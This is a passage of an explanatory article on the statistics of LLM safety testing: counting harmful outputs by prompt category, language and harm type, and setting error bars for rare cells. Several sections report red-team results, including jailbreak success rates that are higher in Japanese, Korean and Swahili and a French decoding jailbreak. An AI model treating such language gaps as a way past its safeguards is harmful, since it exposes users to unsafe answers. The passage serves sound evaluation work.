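# Estimating how often a model fails across prompt categories, languages and harm types, and how uncertain the rare cells are

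## What does a table of failures by prompt category, language and harm type contain?

Developers and government institutes test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for safety by sending them prompts and having people or a second model judge which outputs are harmful. The simplest result is one overall failure rate. Most evaluators want more detail, because a model that seldom gives dangerous answers overall may often give them to people who write in Swahili, to people who ask about medicine, or only to people who do both.

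The evaluator labels each output with the prompt's category (medical, legal, general and so on), its language, and the outcome, which is either "no harm" or one of several harm types. A contingency table counts the outputs with each combination of labels. Each combination is a *cell*, for example medical prompt, Swahili, unsafe medical advice. With three labels per output, the table has three axes, and statisticians call it a *count tensor*.

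The counts in the table are estimates of the shares that the same model and stream of prompts would produce if sampling went on forever. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing model evaluations, likewise treats every evaluation result as a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity. The noise is usually tolerable for an overall failure rate, but a table with three axes has hundreds of cells, and most of the cells for harmful outputs contain one output or none. This raises the questions of how close an estimate for those cells can get to the true share and how anyone could tell.

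### Why totals are not enough

The table's *margins* are its total failures by language and by harm type. They hold far more data than any cell, but publishing them alone doesn't solve the problem, because they don't determine how many failures fall in each cell. Here are two invented sets of 100 failures.

| | A: privacy leak | A: unsafe medical advice | B: privacy leak | B: unsafe medical advice | Total (A and B alike) |
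|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81 | 9 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Swahili | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

In set A, unsafe medical advice makes up one in ten failures in every language. In set B, all of the unsafe medical advice is in Swahili. The four totals are the same for both sets, so publishing only the totals would hide this difference.

*Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (Uhler and Richards, 2017) starts from the classical limits that row and column totals place on a cell. A cell can be at most the smaller of its row and column totals, and at least their sum minus the grand total, or zero if that is negative. For unsafe medical advice in Swahili, both totals are 10 and the grand total is 100, so the cell could be any whole number from 0 to 10. When harms are rare, the lower limit is nearly always zero, so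 we can almost never prove from the totals that a bad cell exists.

Wu and Xiao (2026) point out in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* that the share of people with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan do not determine the share with both. Their data also show that a model's estimate can be close for a total and far off for one cell. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, what share of respondents to a 2017 American survey saw men and women as similar in workplace abilities. Jev returned 61.3%, compared with 63.3% in the survey. For men who described themselves as having traditional values, it returned 16%, compared with 56% in the survey.

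The same thing happens in safety testing. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that AI safety institutes and other government-mandated offices ran on two models in ten languages. English safeguards were generally a little ahead of the others. The language totals don't show the exception on privacy, where the share of acceptable English answers was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

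### A running example

The examples from here on use one invented log of 20,000 outputs, each labelled with one of eight prompt categories, one of ten languages and one of six outcomes. General prompts make up 30% of the traffic, and medical prompts and the six other categories make up 10% each. English accounts for 60%, Swahili for 1%, and the eight other languages for the remaining 39%. The outcome is "no harm" for 99% of outputs, and each of the five harm types, which include unsafe medical advice, accounts for 0.2%. The three labels are nearly independent of one another, except that the true rate of unsafe medical advice is 5% for medical prompts in Swahili.

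| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of prompt category and language | 8 × 10 | 80 |
| Cells | 8 × 10 × 6 | 480 |
| Average outputs per cell | 20,000 ÷ 480 | about 42 |
| Expected failures of any type | 20,000 × 1% | 200 |
| Expected cases of unsafe medical advice | 20,000 × 0.2% | 40 |
| Expected medical prompts in Swahili | 20,000 × 10% × 1% | 20 |
| Expected cases of unsafe medical advice among those 20 | 20 × 5% | 1 |

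The average of 42 outputs per cell is uninformative because the outputs are so unevenly distributed. About 19,800 of them fall in the 80 "no harm" cells. The other 400 cells, which are the ones a safety evaluation is for, share about 200 outputs, an average of half an output each.

If the labels were independent, the Swahili medical cell would hold 10% × 1% × 0.2% of all outputs, or 0.04 expected cases in the log. The actual count is 1, which is 25 times as many. An *interaction* is a difference like this between a cell's count and the count expected from its separate dimensions.

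Totals for pairs of labels help a little. Suppose the log contains 20 medical prompts in Swahili, two cases of unsafe medical advice in Swahili across all prompt categories, and five such cases on medical prompts across all languages. The three-way bounds in Uhler and Richards then put the number of cases on Swahili medical prompts between 0 and 2. This range is much narrower than the single totals allow, but the failure rate could still be as low as 0% or as high as 10%.

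### Cell mass and failure rate

Two different numbers can describe how common a failure is. The *cell mass*, written P, is the share of all outputs that fall in a cell. The *failure rate*, written q, is the share of outputs within one *prompt group* that show a given harm, where a prompt group is one combination of prompt category and language before anyone knows the outcome. The example has 80 prompt groups. The two numbers are linked by a multiplication:

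P = (the prompt group's share of all outputs) × q

For unsafe medical advice in Swahili this gives 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one output in 20,000.

A developer needs P to work out how many dangerous answers go out each week, while someone in Nairobi deciding whether to trust the model with a question about a child's fever needs q, which in their case is one in twenty.

Even a small value of P can mean many failures at scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user sent one message a week and the traffic looked like the invented log, a cell with a mass of 0.00005 would produce 60,000 cases of unsafe medical advice every week.

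People often call a cell "rare" without saying whether its share of traffic or its failure rate is small. English general prompts make up 18% of the traffic, so the log contains about 3,600 of them. If a harm turns up once in every 3,600 of these prompts, the expected number of failures is one, the same as in the Swahili medical cell. The two cells also have the same mass, but in English the evaluator has thousands of outputs and good grounds for saying that the failure seldom happens. In the Swahili medical cell, the failure rate is high for this model, and the evaluator has few outputs from which to estimate it.

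Combining labels quickly produces groups with few examples, even in fairly large data sets. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. A quarter of the 32 subgroups have fewer than ten patients. The researchers note that analysts tend to drop such groups or merge them into a catch-all category, which hides their individual results.

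### Three ways to collect the counts

The same table of counts can come from quite different procedures, and what counts as chance depends on the procedure.

With **logged traffic**, the evaluator draws outputs at random from what the model produced in use. Only the total of 20,000 is fixed. The number of Swahili medical prompts varies by chance, averaging 20, but 15 or 25 would not be unusual. *Optimal Estimation of Discrete Multiview Distributions under Heteroskedastic Multinomial Sampling* (Tang, Chhor and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, called *multinomial sampling*, in which each of n outputs lands independently in a cell with probability equal to that cell's mass in the true table. The expected count in each cell is n times its mass. The counts depend slightly on one another because the total is fixed, so more outputs in one cell mean fewer in the rest. Real logs don't fully meet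 the independence assumption. For example, forty near-identical questions from one user provide much less information than forty questions from different users.

In a **quota design**, the evaluator decides in advance how many prompts go into each prompt group, so only the outcomes within each group are random. The institutes' multilingual test used this design, with 251 jailbreaking prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated the prompts from English into the other languages, in some cases only in part. The harm category describes the prompt, and the outcome label records only whether the answer was acceptable.

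Quota data estimate failure rates directly, but they do not give cell masses, because the evaluator chose the group sizes. Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, illustrates the problem with a blood test for diabetes. Researchers tried the test on 70 diabetics and 510 healthy people, and 56 diabetics and 49 healthy people tested positive. In a population where 6% have diabetes, 34.7% of people who test positive have the disease. Dividing the 56 diabetics by all 105 positives gives 53%, which is too high because the researchers chose a sample with a larger share of diabetics than the population.

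The equivalent mistake in the running example would be large. If each of the 80 prompt groups gets an equal quota of 250 prompts, Swahili medical prompts account for about a quarter of all the unsafe medical advice in the data, but in real traffic they account for one case in forty. To get P from quota data, an evaluator has to find the traffic shares elsewhere and multiply the failure rates by them.

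The evaluator can also collect **repeated outputs** for the same prompts. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, took about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of an existing safety benchmark, and sampled each one 20 to 100 times, depending on the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. Broadwater models the number of failures on a prompt as binomial, like the number of heads in a run of tosses with a biased coin.

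Running each prompt many times can distinguish two situations that look the same when each prompt is run once. A failure rate of 5% across 20 Swahili medical prompts might mean that one prompt fails every time, or that every prompt fails one time in twenty. A hundred outputs per prompt would make the difference obvious. However, those 2,000 outputs would still come from only 20 prompts, and if those prompts are unusually easy, more repetition will not reveal it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as draws from a larger unseen population, and separates the variation due to which questions were drawn from the variation in how the model answers them. Treating repeated answers to one question as independent draws gives the wrong uncertainty for the score.

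### How to state an error

Suppose the model gave unsafe advice on two of the 20 Swahili medical prompts in the log, and its true failure rate on such prompts is 5%. The estimated failure rate is 10%. The *absolute error*, the size of the gap between the two rates, is 5 percentage points. The *relative error*, the absolute error divided by the true rate, is 100%.

Expressed as a cell mass, the same two failures give an estimate of 2 in 20,000, or 0.0001, against a true value of 0.00005. The relative error is still 100%, but the absolute error shrinks to 0.00005, which looks very accurate. An estimate of zero would have the same absolute error but miss the problem entirely. Readers therefore need to check whether a claim that a method estimates a table accurately refers to relative or absolute error.

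The error of an estimate from one log is partly luck, so statisticians describe an estimator by what it would do over many logs. If the evaluator could repeatedly draw 20,000 outputs, the Swahili medical cell would contain no failures in about 37% of the logs, one in another 37%, two in 18%, and three or more in 8%. *Bias* is the difference between the average of the estimates over all those logs and the true value. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Herlihy and colleagues use the standard formula, in which an estimator's mean squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance. Plain counting has no bias, so all of its error is variance. Drawing repeated outputs for the same prompts removes only part of that variance. In Miller's worked example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, unlimited repeats would cut it by at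 most two-thirds.

The *standard error* is the square root of an estimate's variance, so it has the same units as the estimate. For counts in the running log, the standard error is about 54 in the largest cell (English, general, no harm), where the expected count is 3,564. For unsafe medical advice in Swahili, it is about 1, on an expected count of 1. Noise whose variance differs from cell to cell is *heteroskedastic*. Tang and colleagues describe rare cells as much less noisy than common ones, which is right in absolute terms, but as a share of the expected count the noise is about 100% in the Swahili cell and only 1.5% in the largest one.

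A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time. Miller's interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent observations follow a bell curve. It works well with thousands of questions, but is less reliable for the Swahili medical group, which has only twenty questions and perhaps one failure.

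## How wide is the error bar of a single cell?

The error bar of a single cell shows its standard error, which depends on the cell's mass and the number of outputs.

### The error of a cell mass

Give each output a score of 1 if it lands in the cell and 0 if it lands anywhere else. The score is 1 with probability P, so its average is P. Its variance is the average squared distance from P:

P × (1 − P)² + (1 − P) × P² = P(1 − P)

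The variances of independent outputs add up, so the count over n outputs has a variance of nP(1 − P). The estimated cell mass is the count divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard error, and dividing that by P gives the relative version:

standard error = √(P(1 − P) / n)

relative standard error = √((1 − P) / (nP))

Here are both for four cells of the running example, where n is 20,000.

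| Cell | P | Expected count | Standard error | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, general, no harm | 0.178 | 3,564 | 0.0027 | 1.5% |
| Swahili, general, no harm | 0.0030 | 59 | 0.00038 | 13% |
| English, general, unsafe medical advice | 0.00036 | 7 | 0.00013 | 37% |
| Swahili, medical, unsafe medical advice | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | 100% |

The absolute error shrinks from row to row while the relative error grows, because the standard error is roughly proportional to the square root of the cell's mass. If one cell is 100 times rarer than another, its standard error is only about 10 times smaller, so the error is about 10 times larger as a share of the cell's mass.

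Relative error is usually the more important measure for a safety evaluation. If a developer used the log to estimate the 60,000 weekly cases of unsafe medical advice, the standard error would also be 60,000, or 100% in relative terms.

When P is small, 1 − P is almost 1, and the relative error is close to 1/√(nP). Since nP is the expected number of events, the precision of a rare cell depends on that number, however large the log is. Four expected events give a relative error of 50%, 25 give 20%, and about 100 give 10%. In the Swahili medical cell, 100 expected events would require two million outputs, a hundred times the size of the log.

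For this reason, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the target precision relative to the proportion. An estimate of zero for the Swahili medical cell would meet a target of plus or minus one percentage point, even if the evaluator had no data.

### The error of a failure rate

The same derivation works inside a prompt group. With m prompts and a true failure rate of q, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/m). For 20 Swahili medical prompts and a rate of 5%, it is 4.9 percentage points. For the overall failure rate of 1% across 20,000 outputs, it is 0.07 points. The group's error bar is about 70 times as wide as the overall one, and a reader who sees only the overall rate can't tell.

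The 4.9-point error is 97% of the true rate, slightly less than the 100% for the cell mass. The cell mass is a little noisier because the number of Swahili medical prompts in a log also varies by chance. Fixing that number with a quota removes this extra noise, but a quota of 20 would hardly help because almost all of the noise comes from how many of the 20 prompts fail.

### Why the average group size misleads

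The log has 20,000 outputs in 80 prompt groups, an average of 250 per group. An evaluator who uses 250 as the sample size gets a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for a failure rate of 5%. For Swahili medical prompts, the correct standard error is 3.5 times as large.

An error bar based on the mean group size would also be too narrow for the table as a whole. The variance of a failure rate is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of prompts in the group, and the mean of 1/m is always at least 1 divided by the mean of m. For example, two groups of 20 and 480 prompts have a mean size of 250, and 1/250 is 0.004. The mean of 1/20 and 1/480 is 0.026, about 6.5 times as large, because the small group raises the mean variance far more than the large group lowers it. The two calculations agree only when every group has the same size.

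In the running example, if the eight languages other than English and Swahili have equal shares of traffic, 64 of the 80 groups have fewer than 250 prompts. The mean of 1/m across groups, where m is the number of prompts in a group, is then 0.012. At any given failure rate, the average variance is therefore three times what it would be if every group had 250 prompts. An evaluation report should give the number of prompts in each group, or at least in the smallest ones.

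### Why the usual interval fails at small counts

These standard errors depend on the true failure rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. The usual interval, called the normal or Wald interval, substitutes the observed rate and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of it.

With one failure in 20 prompts, the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width, as if 20 prompts were enough to know the failure rate exactly.

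If the true failure rate is 5%, the probability of seeing no failures in 20 prompts is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With that rate and sample size, a normal interval labelled "95%" contains the true rate in only 64% of samples. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws new samples from the observed data, has the same defect, because resampling 20 clean outputs produces only clean outputs. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, notes that the interval then has zero width.

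There are several better intervals, and standard software computes them.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every candidate failure rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate, whereas the normal interval calculates it from the observed rate. If a model fails on none of 20 prompts, a candidate rate of 10% has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the observed rate of zero is within 1.96 standard errors and 10% is in the interval. A candidate rate of 20% has a standard error of 8.9 points, which puts zero more than 1.96 standard errors away, so 20% is excluded.

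The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the failure rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain no more failures than the evaluator saw. Its lower end is the rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain at least that many.

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution over how plausible each failure rate is before seeing the data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, observing x failures in m prompts updates it to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + m − x. The interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

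| 95% interval | 0 failures in 20 | 1 failure in 20 | 2 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 3.0% to 30.4% |

The intervals in the last three rows are similar, and all of them are wide. One failure in 20 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% and with one above 20%.

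### How often the intervals contain the truth

An interval's *coverage* is the share of samples in which it contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations.

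Even with 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at all four sample sizes, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. The normal interval also failed on real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where it had zero width for some models and extended above 100% for others.

Bowyer and colleagues averaged the 2.5-point shortfall over rates from the whole range, only about a tenth of which lie within five points of 0 or 1. Nearly every harm cell in a safety table lies that close, so the average probably understates the shortfall for those cells. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used a harder set of twelve rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of either end. The results for sample sizes up to 100 were as follows.

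| 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage at any rate and size |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (favours rates near 0 and 1) | 95.6% | 89.0% |

The normal interval's coverage was 69% with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. Its worst-case coverage is very low because, at a true rate of 2%, about three-quarters of samples of 15 contain no failure, and each of those gives an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate.

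Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data, warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and builds both choices into a Python package called evalstats. The package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by the simulations. The Swahili medical group averages 20 prompts, so it would usually have enough, but in about one log in ten it would have fewer than 15 by chance.

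However, a minimum number of prompts is a poor safeguard for rare harms, because the reliability of the normal interval depends on the expected number of failures. The English general group has 3,600 prompts and would easily meet such a minimum. But a harm that occurs on average once in 3,600 prompts will be missing from 37% of logs of that size, and in those logs the normal interval will have zero width.

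No simple sample-size threshold makes the normal interval reliable. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then falls to 79.2% at 592.

The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, for which the upper end of the normal interval is about 2.96/n. This is just above the true rate of 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one failure, and their intervals all miss the true rate once n reaches 592.

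Many textbooks allow the normal interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues proved that in large samples, coverage can still drop to 87.5% or lower with a minimum of 5, and to 92.6% or lower with a minimum of 10. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

Statisticians disagree mildly about which replacement is best. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favors the Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's, and finds that the exact interval is only modestly wider. The exact interval seems a sensible choice for a cell where a serious harm may go undetected, because its coverage never falls below 95% and it raises the upper limit at zero failures by less than one percentage point in the example.

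The uniform prior can make the estimated failure rate too high when failures are rare. It works like adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data, so after 20 clean prompts the average of the resulting distribution is 1/22, or 4.5%. If an evaluator used that average for each of the five harm types and added them up, the total harm rate would be about 23% in a group with no observed harm. A prior based on data from other cells could be more realistic, but it could also hide a cell with a high failure rate.

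Choosing a different interval can't make up for missing data. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* compared the normal, exact, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals and found that they perform similarly once the evaluator requires a set relative precision as well as good coverage. Each interval accounts only for sampling noise in a single cell. It doesn't correct for the fact that an evaluator who reads hundreds of cells will find some alarming ones by chance, or that a judge can mislabel an output.

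### What a count of zero means

Zero will be the most common failure count in the harm cells of the running example, and the natural estimate for a cell with no failures is a failure rate of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites reliability engineering research that treats this estimate as inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk. An upper limit on the failure rate is more useful.

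To find one, ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. The probability of m clean prompts in a row is (1 − q)ᵐ. Setting it to 5% and solving for q gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

If the model answers 20 Swahili medical questions and all 20 answers are safe, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it gives unsafe advice less than 14% of the time. The exact interval in the table above ends at 16.8% because it is two-sided, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

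The upper limit is about 3/m, a well-known shortcut called the *rule of three*. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q. For 20 prompts the rule gives 15%, a little above the exact answer, and for larger samples the two are almost identical.

The rule of three can also be used in reverse, to find how many prompts without a failure are needed to support a claim of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. The rule of three gives 300. At the traffic shares in the example, a log would need about 300,000 outputs to contain that many Swahili medical prompts. Showing that the Swahili rate is no higher than the 0.2% average for unsafe medical advice would take about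 1,500 Swahili medical prompts without a failure, and so a log of about 1.5 million outputs.

An exact interval can't produce a useful lower limit from a clean sample either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a model at two temperature settings. At one setting the model produced no harmful outputs, and the lower limit was zero. At the other it produced four, and the limits changed abruptly as sampling went on. Likewise, in the running example, if the first 20 Swahili medical prompts are clean and the 21st fails, the upper limit of the two-sided exact interval jumps from 16.8% to 23.8%.

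Kaur also suggests measuring how much a clean result should change someone's mind by comparing its probability under a dangerous failure rate with its probability under an acceptable one. Suppose these rates are 5% and 0.2% for the Swahili medical group. The probability that all twenty prompts come back clean is then 36% under the dangerous rate and 96% under the acceptable one, a ratio of 0.37. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the dangerous rate a probability of 27%.

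If the same 20 prompts produce exactly one failure, the ratio is 9.8 in the other direction, and the reader should move to 91%. With so few prompts, one failure is therefore much stronger evidence than no failures.

This imbalance can reverse in larger tests. Kaur's example is a 520-prompt benchmark used to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. In that test, seeing no harmful outputs provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing one. The comparison is a little odd, though, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is also evidence for the 0.5% rate.

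### When many outputs come from the same prompts

Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 20 Swahili medical prompts 50 times to get more data. For the resulting 1,000 outputs, the formula for independent outputs gives a standard error of 0.7 points. This is too small, because outputs from the same prompt tend to fail together.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought this problem to the attention of people who test language models. Its remedy, *clustered standard errors*, comes from the social sciences. For every pair of answers in the same cluster, the method multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the usual variance. When answers in a cluster tend to be good or bad together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. If the answers within each cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

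The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading-comprehension test that asks several questions about each passage. On MGSM, a set of mathematics questions in many languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The MGSM result matters for multilingual safety tests because ten translations of one prompt provide less information about the overall failure rate than ten separate prompts.

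A simpler formula is handy for planning. Let ρ be the *within-prompt correlation*, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If it is 0, all prompts are equally likely to fail. If it is 1, each prompt either always fails or never does. With K outputs per prompt, the variance of the failure rate is larger than for independent outputs by a factor called the *design effect*:

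design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short proof. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Each output shares its prompt with K − 1 others, and its covariance with each of them is ρ times the variance of one output.

If the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, the design effect for 50 outputs per prompt is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5. The 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.5 points, five times the 0.7 from the simple formula. Sampling more outputs from these 20 prompts would barely reduce the error, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 20/0.5, or 40, independent outputs.

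A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a believable situation. If nine in ten prompts never fail and one in ten fails half the time, the overall failure rate is 5% and the correlation is 0.47. Published values vary a good deal with the task:

- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.17, and the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones. The confidence intervals in the main results were roughly 2.3 times too narrow, as the paper itself acknowledges.
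- *Who Gets Named* (2026), on which people language models mention in their answers, sampled each prompt 20 times. With a correlation of 0.26, its 2,400 outputs were worth 407.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation was around 0.9, and the correction widened the interval from plus or minus 1.2 points to plus or minus 7.5.

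Clustering can help in comparing two models. If both answer the same prompts, an unusually hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends analysing the differences prompt by prompt.

The clustered standard error has the same weakness as the normal interval when data are scarce. If none of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, every output equals the average, so the error bar has zero width. In simulations with small samples of clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction also had poor coverage. Only a Bayesian model kept the right coverage at every sample size. It gives each cluster its own success rate and treats those rates as draws around an overall rate.

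The rule of three goes wrong here too, putting the upper limit at 0.3% for 1,000 clean outputs. But suppose, as above, that one in ten of all possible Swahili medical prompts fails half the time. A sample of 20 prompts would miss all the bad ones with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. All 1,000 outputs would then almost certainly be clean, although the true failure rate is 5%. The evaluator also can't estimate the correlation from a clean sample, so the estimate has to come from other prompts or earlier tests.

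## What can the cells of a real multilingual safety test show?

Vij and colleagues describe a multilingual exercise that suits these formulas because its results are split by language and harm category.

### Results of the joint exercise

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with downloadable weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave a first summary of the results in February 2025, so both models are now old. A third model, the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators then checked the marks and overruled the judge where they disagreed.

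On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The institutes don't reveal which model is which. Every language scored above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and none fell more than about 10 to 15 points below English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable for at least one of the models. Protection against intellectual property violations was the strongest in most languages. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a category.

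The table has gaps because the Cantonese and Farsi tests are incomplete. The full test has 699 prompts per language, but the Cantonese version has only 148, on privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi version has 248, on those two categories and non-violent crime. Neither includes jailbreaking, the category with the worst results in the other languages, so an overall Cantonese or Farsi score would look too good compared with a Japanese one. Vij and colleagues say they may have left such languages out of the headline figures.

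The language label also refers to the prompt, and the model may answer in another language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Some answers passed only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. For example, a French prompt told a model to avoid technical topics and then asked it to decode a question about the Moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and this counted as acceptable.

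### How precise the cells are

The table shows how far a 95% normal interval extends to either side of the observed rate. The normal interval is adequate here because failures are common.

| Prompts | Where this number applies | Half-width at 85% acceptable | Half-width at 74% acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Privacy, in Cantonese and Farsi | 10.1 points | 12.4 points |
| 100 | Violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property | 7.0 points | 8.6 points |
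| 148 | Privacy, full set | 5.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 251 | Jailbreaking | 4.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 699 | All five categories | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |

A gap between two languages is noisier than either rate. With separate samples of 100 prompts and rates near 85%, the gap's interval has a half-width of about 10 points, so two languages that differ by 5 points in such a category could easily have the same true rate. The 31-point gap between the models in Swahili is much too large to be sampling noise. Over all 699 prompts, the half-width for a gap is about 4 points, so a language 10 points behind English really is behind on this set of prompts, while French's deficit of about one point could be chance.

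Some of the reported differences between languages amount to only a few answers. Japan's team found that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of the Japanese prompts in a privacy dataset and 89.6% of the English ones. With 48 prompts, that is 44 acceptable answers in Japanese and 43 in English. The team says the results were slightly safer in Japanese but asks for a larger set of prompts. Both models also did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French than in English on 36 privacy prompts, a difference of two or three answers.

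Very large differences are visible even in small groups. In French, both models scored above 90% against one type of jailbreak and about 20% against another. The jailbreaking set covers 16 types, which works out to about 16 prompts per type. If 15 of 16 answers were acceptable for one type and 3 of 16 for the other, the Wilson intervals would be 72% to 99% and 7% to 43%.

### Comparing a prompt with its translation

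Two rates can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap, so the common check for overlap is too strict. Japan's team reports that jailbreaks worked on one model 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. With 251 prompts in each language, the intervals are 27% to 39% and 18% to 28%, which overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference is 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero.

That calculation treats the Japanese and English prompts as separate samples. Since each Japanese prompt is a translation of an English one, the evaluator can do better by comparing the answers within each pair. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the Japanese prompt leads to a failure, c the number in which only the English prompt does, and N the total number of pairs.

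difference in failure rates = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Prompts that fail in both languages cancel out of the difference in failure rates, as they do when two models answer the same prompts. If 38 jailbreaks in the Japanese example worked in both languages, 45 would have worked only in Japanese and 20 only in English, and the half-width of the interval for the difference would fall from 7.8 points to 6.2.

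Annotators on Korea's team found 127 such pairs in which the two answers really differed. The jailbreak worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. If the languages were equally vulnerable, we would expect about 64 pairs each way, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The Korean count is six standard deviations above that. The pairs aren't fully independent, because both models answered each prompt and their failures may coincide. But even if the models always failed together, the imbalance would exceed four standard deviations.

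A difference within a single pair is weak evidence, because the institutes analysed only one run per language and answers vary from run to run. This randomness adds to both counts about equally, so it can't explain a split of 98 to 29. But it could explain many of the 21 pairs in which only the Farsi answer was unacceptable. Concluding from those pairs that Farsi is less safe would also require the number of pairs in which only the English answer was unacceptable, which the Farsi results don't include.

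### Zero failures in English and a few in other languages

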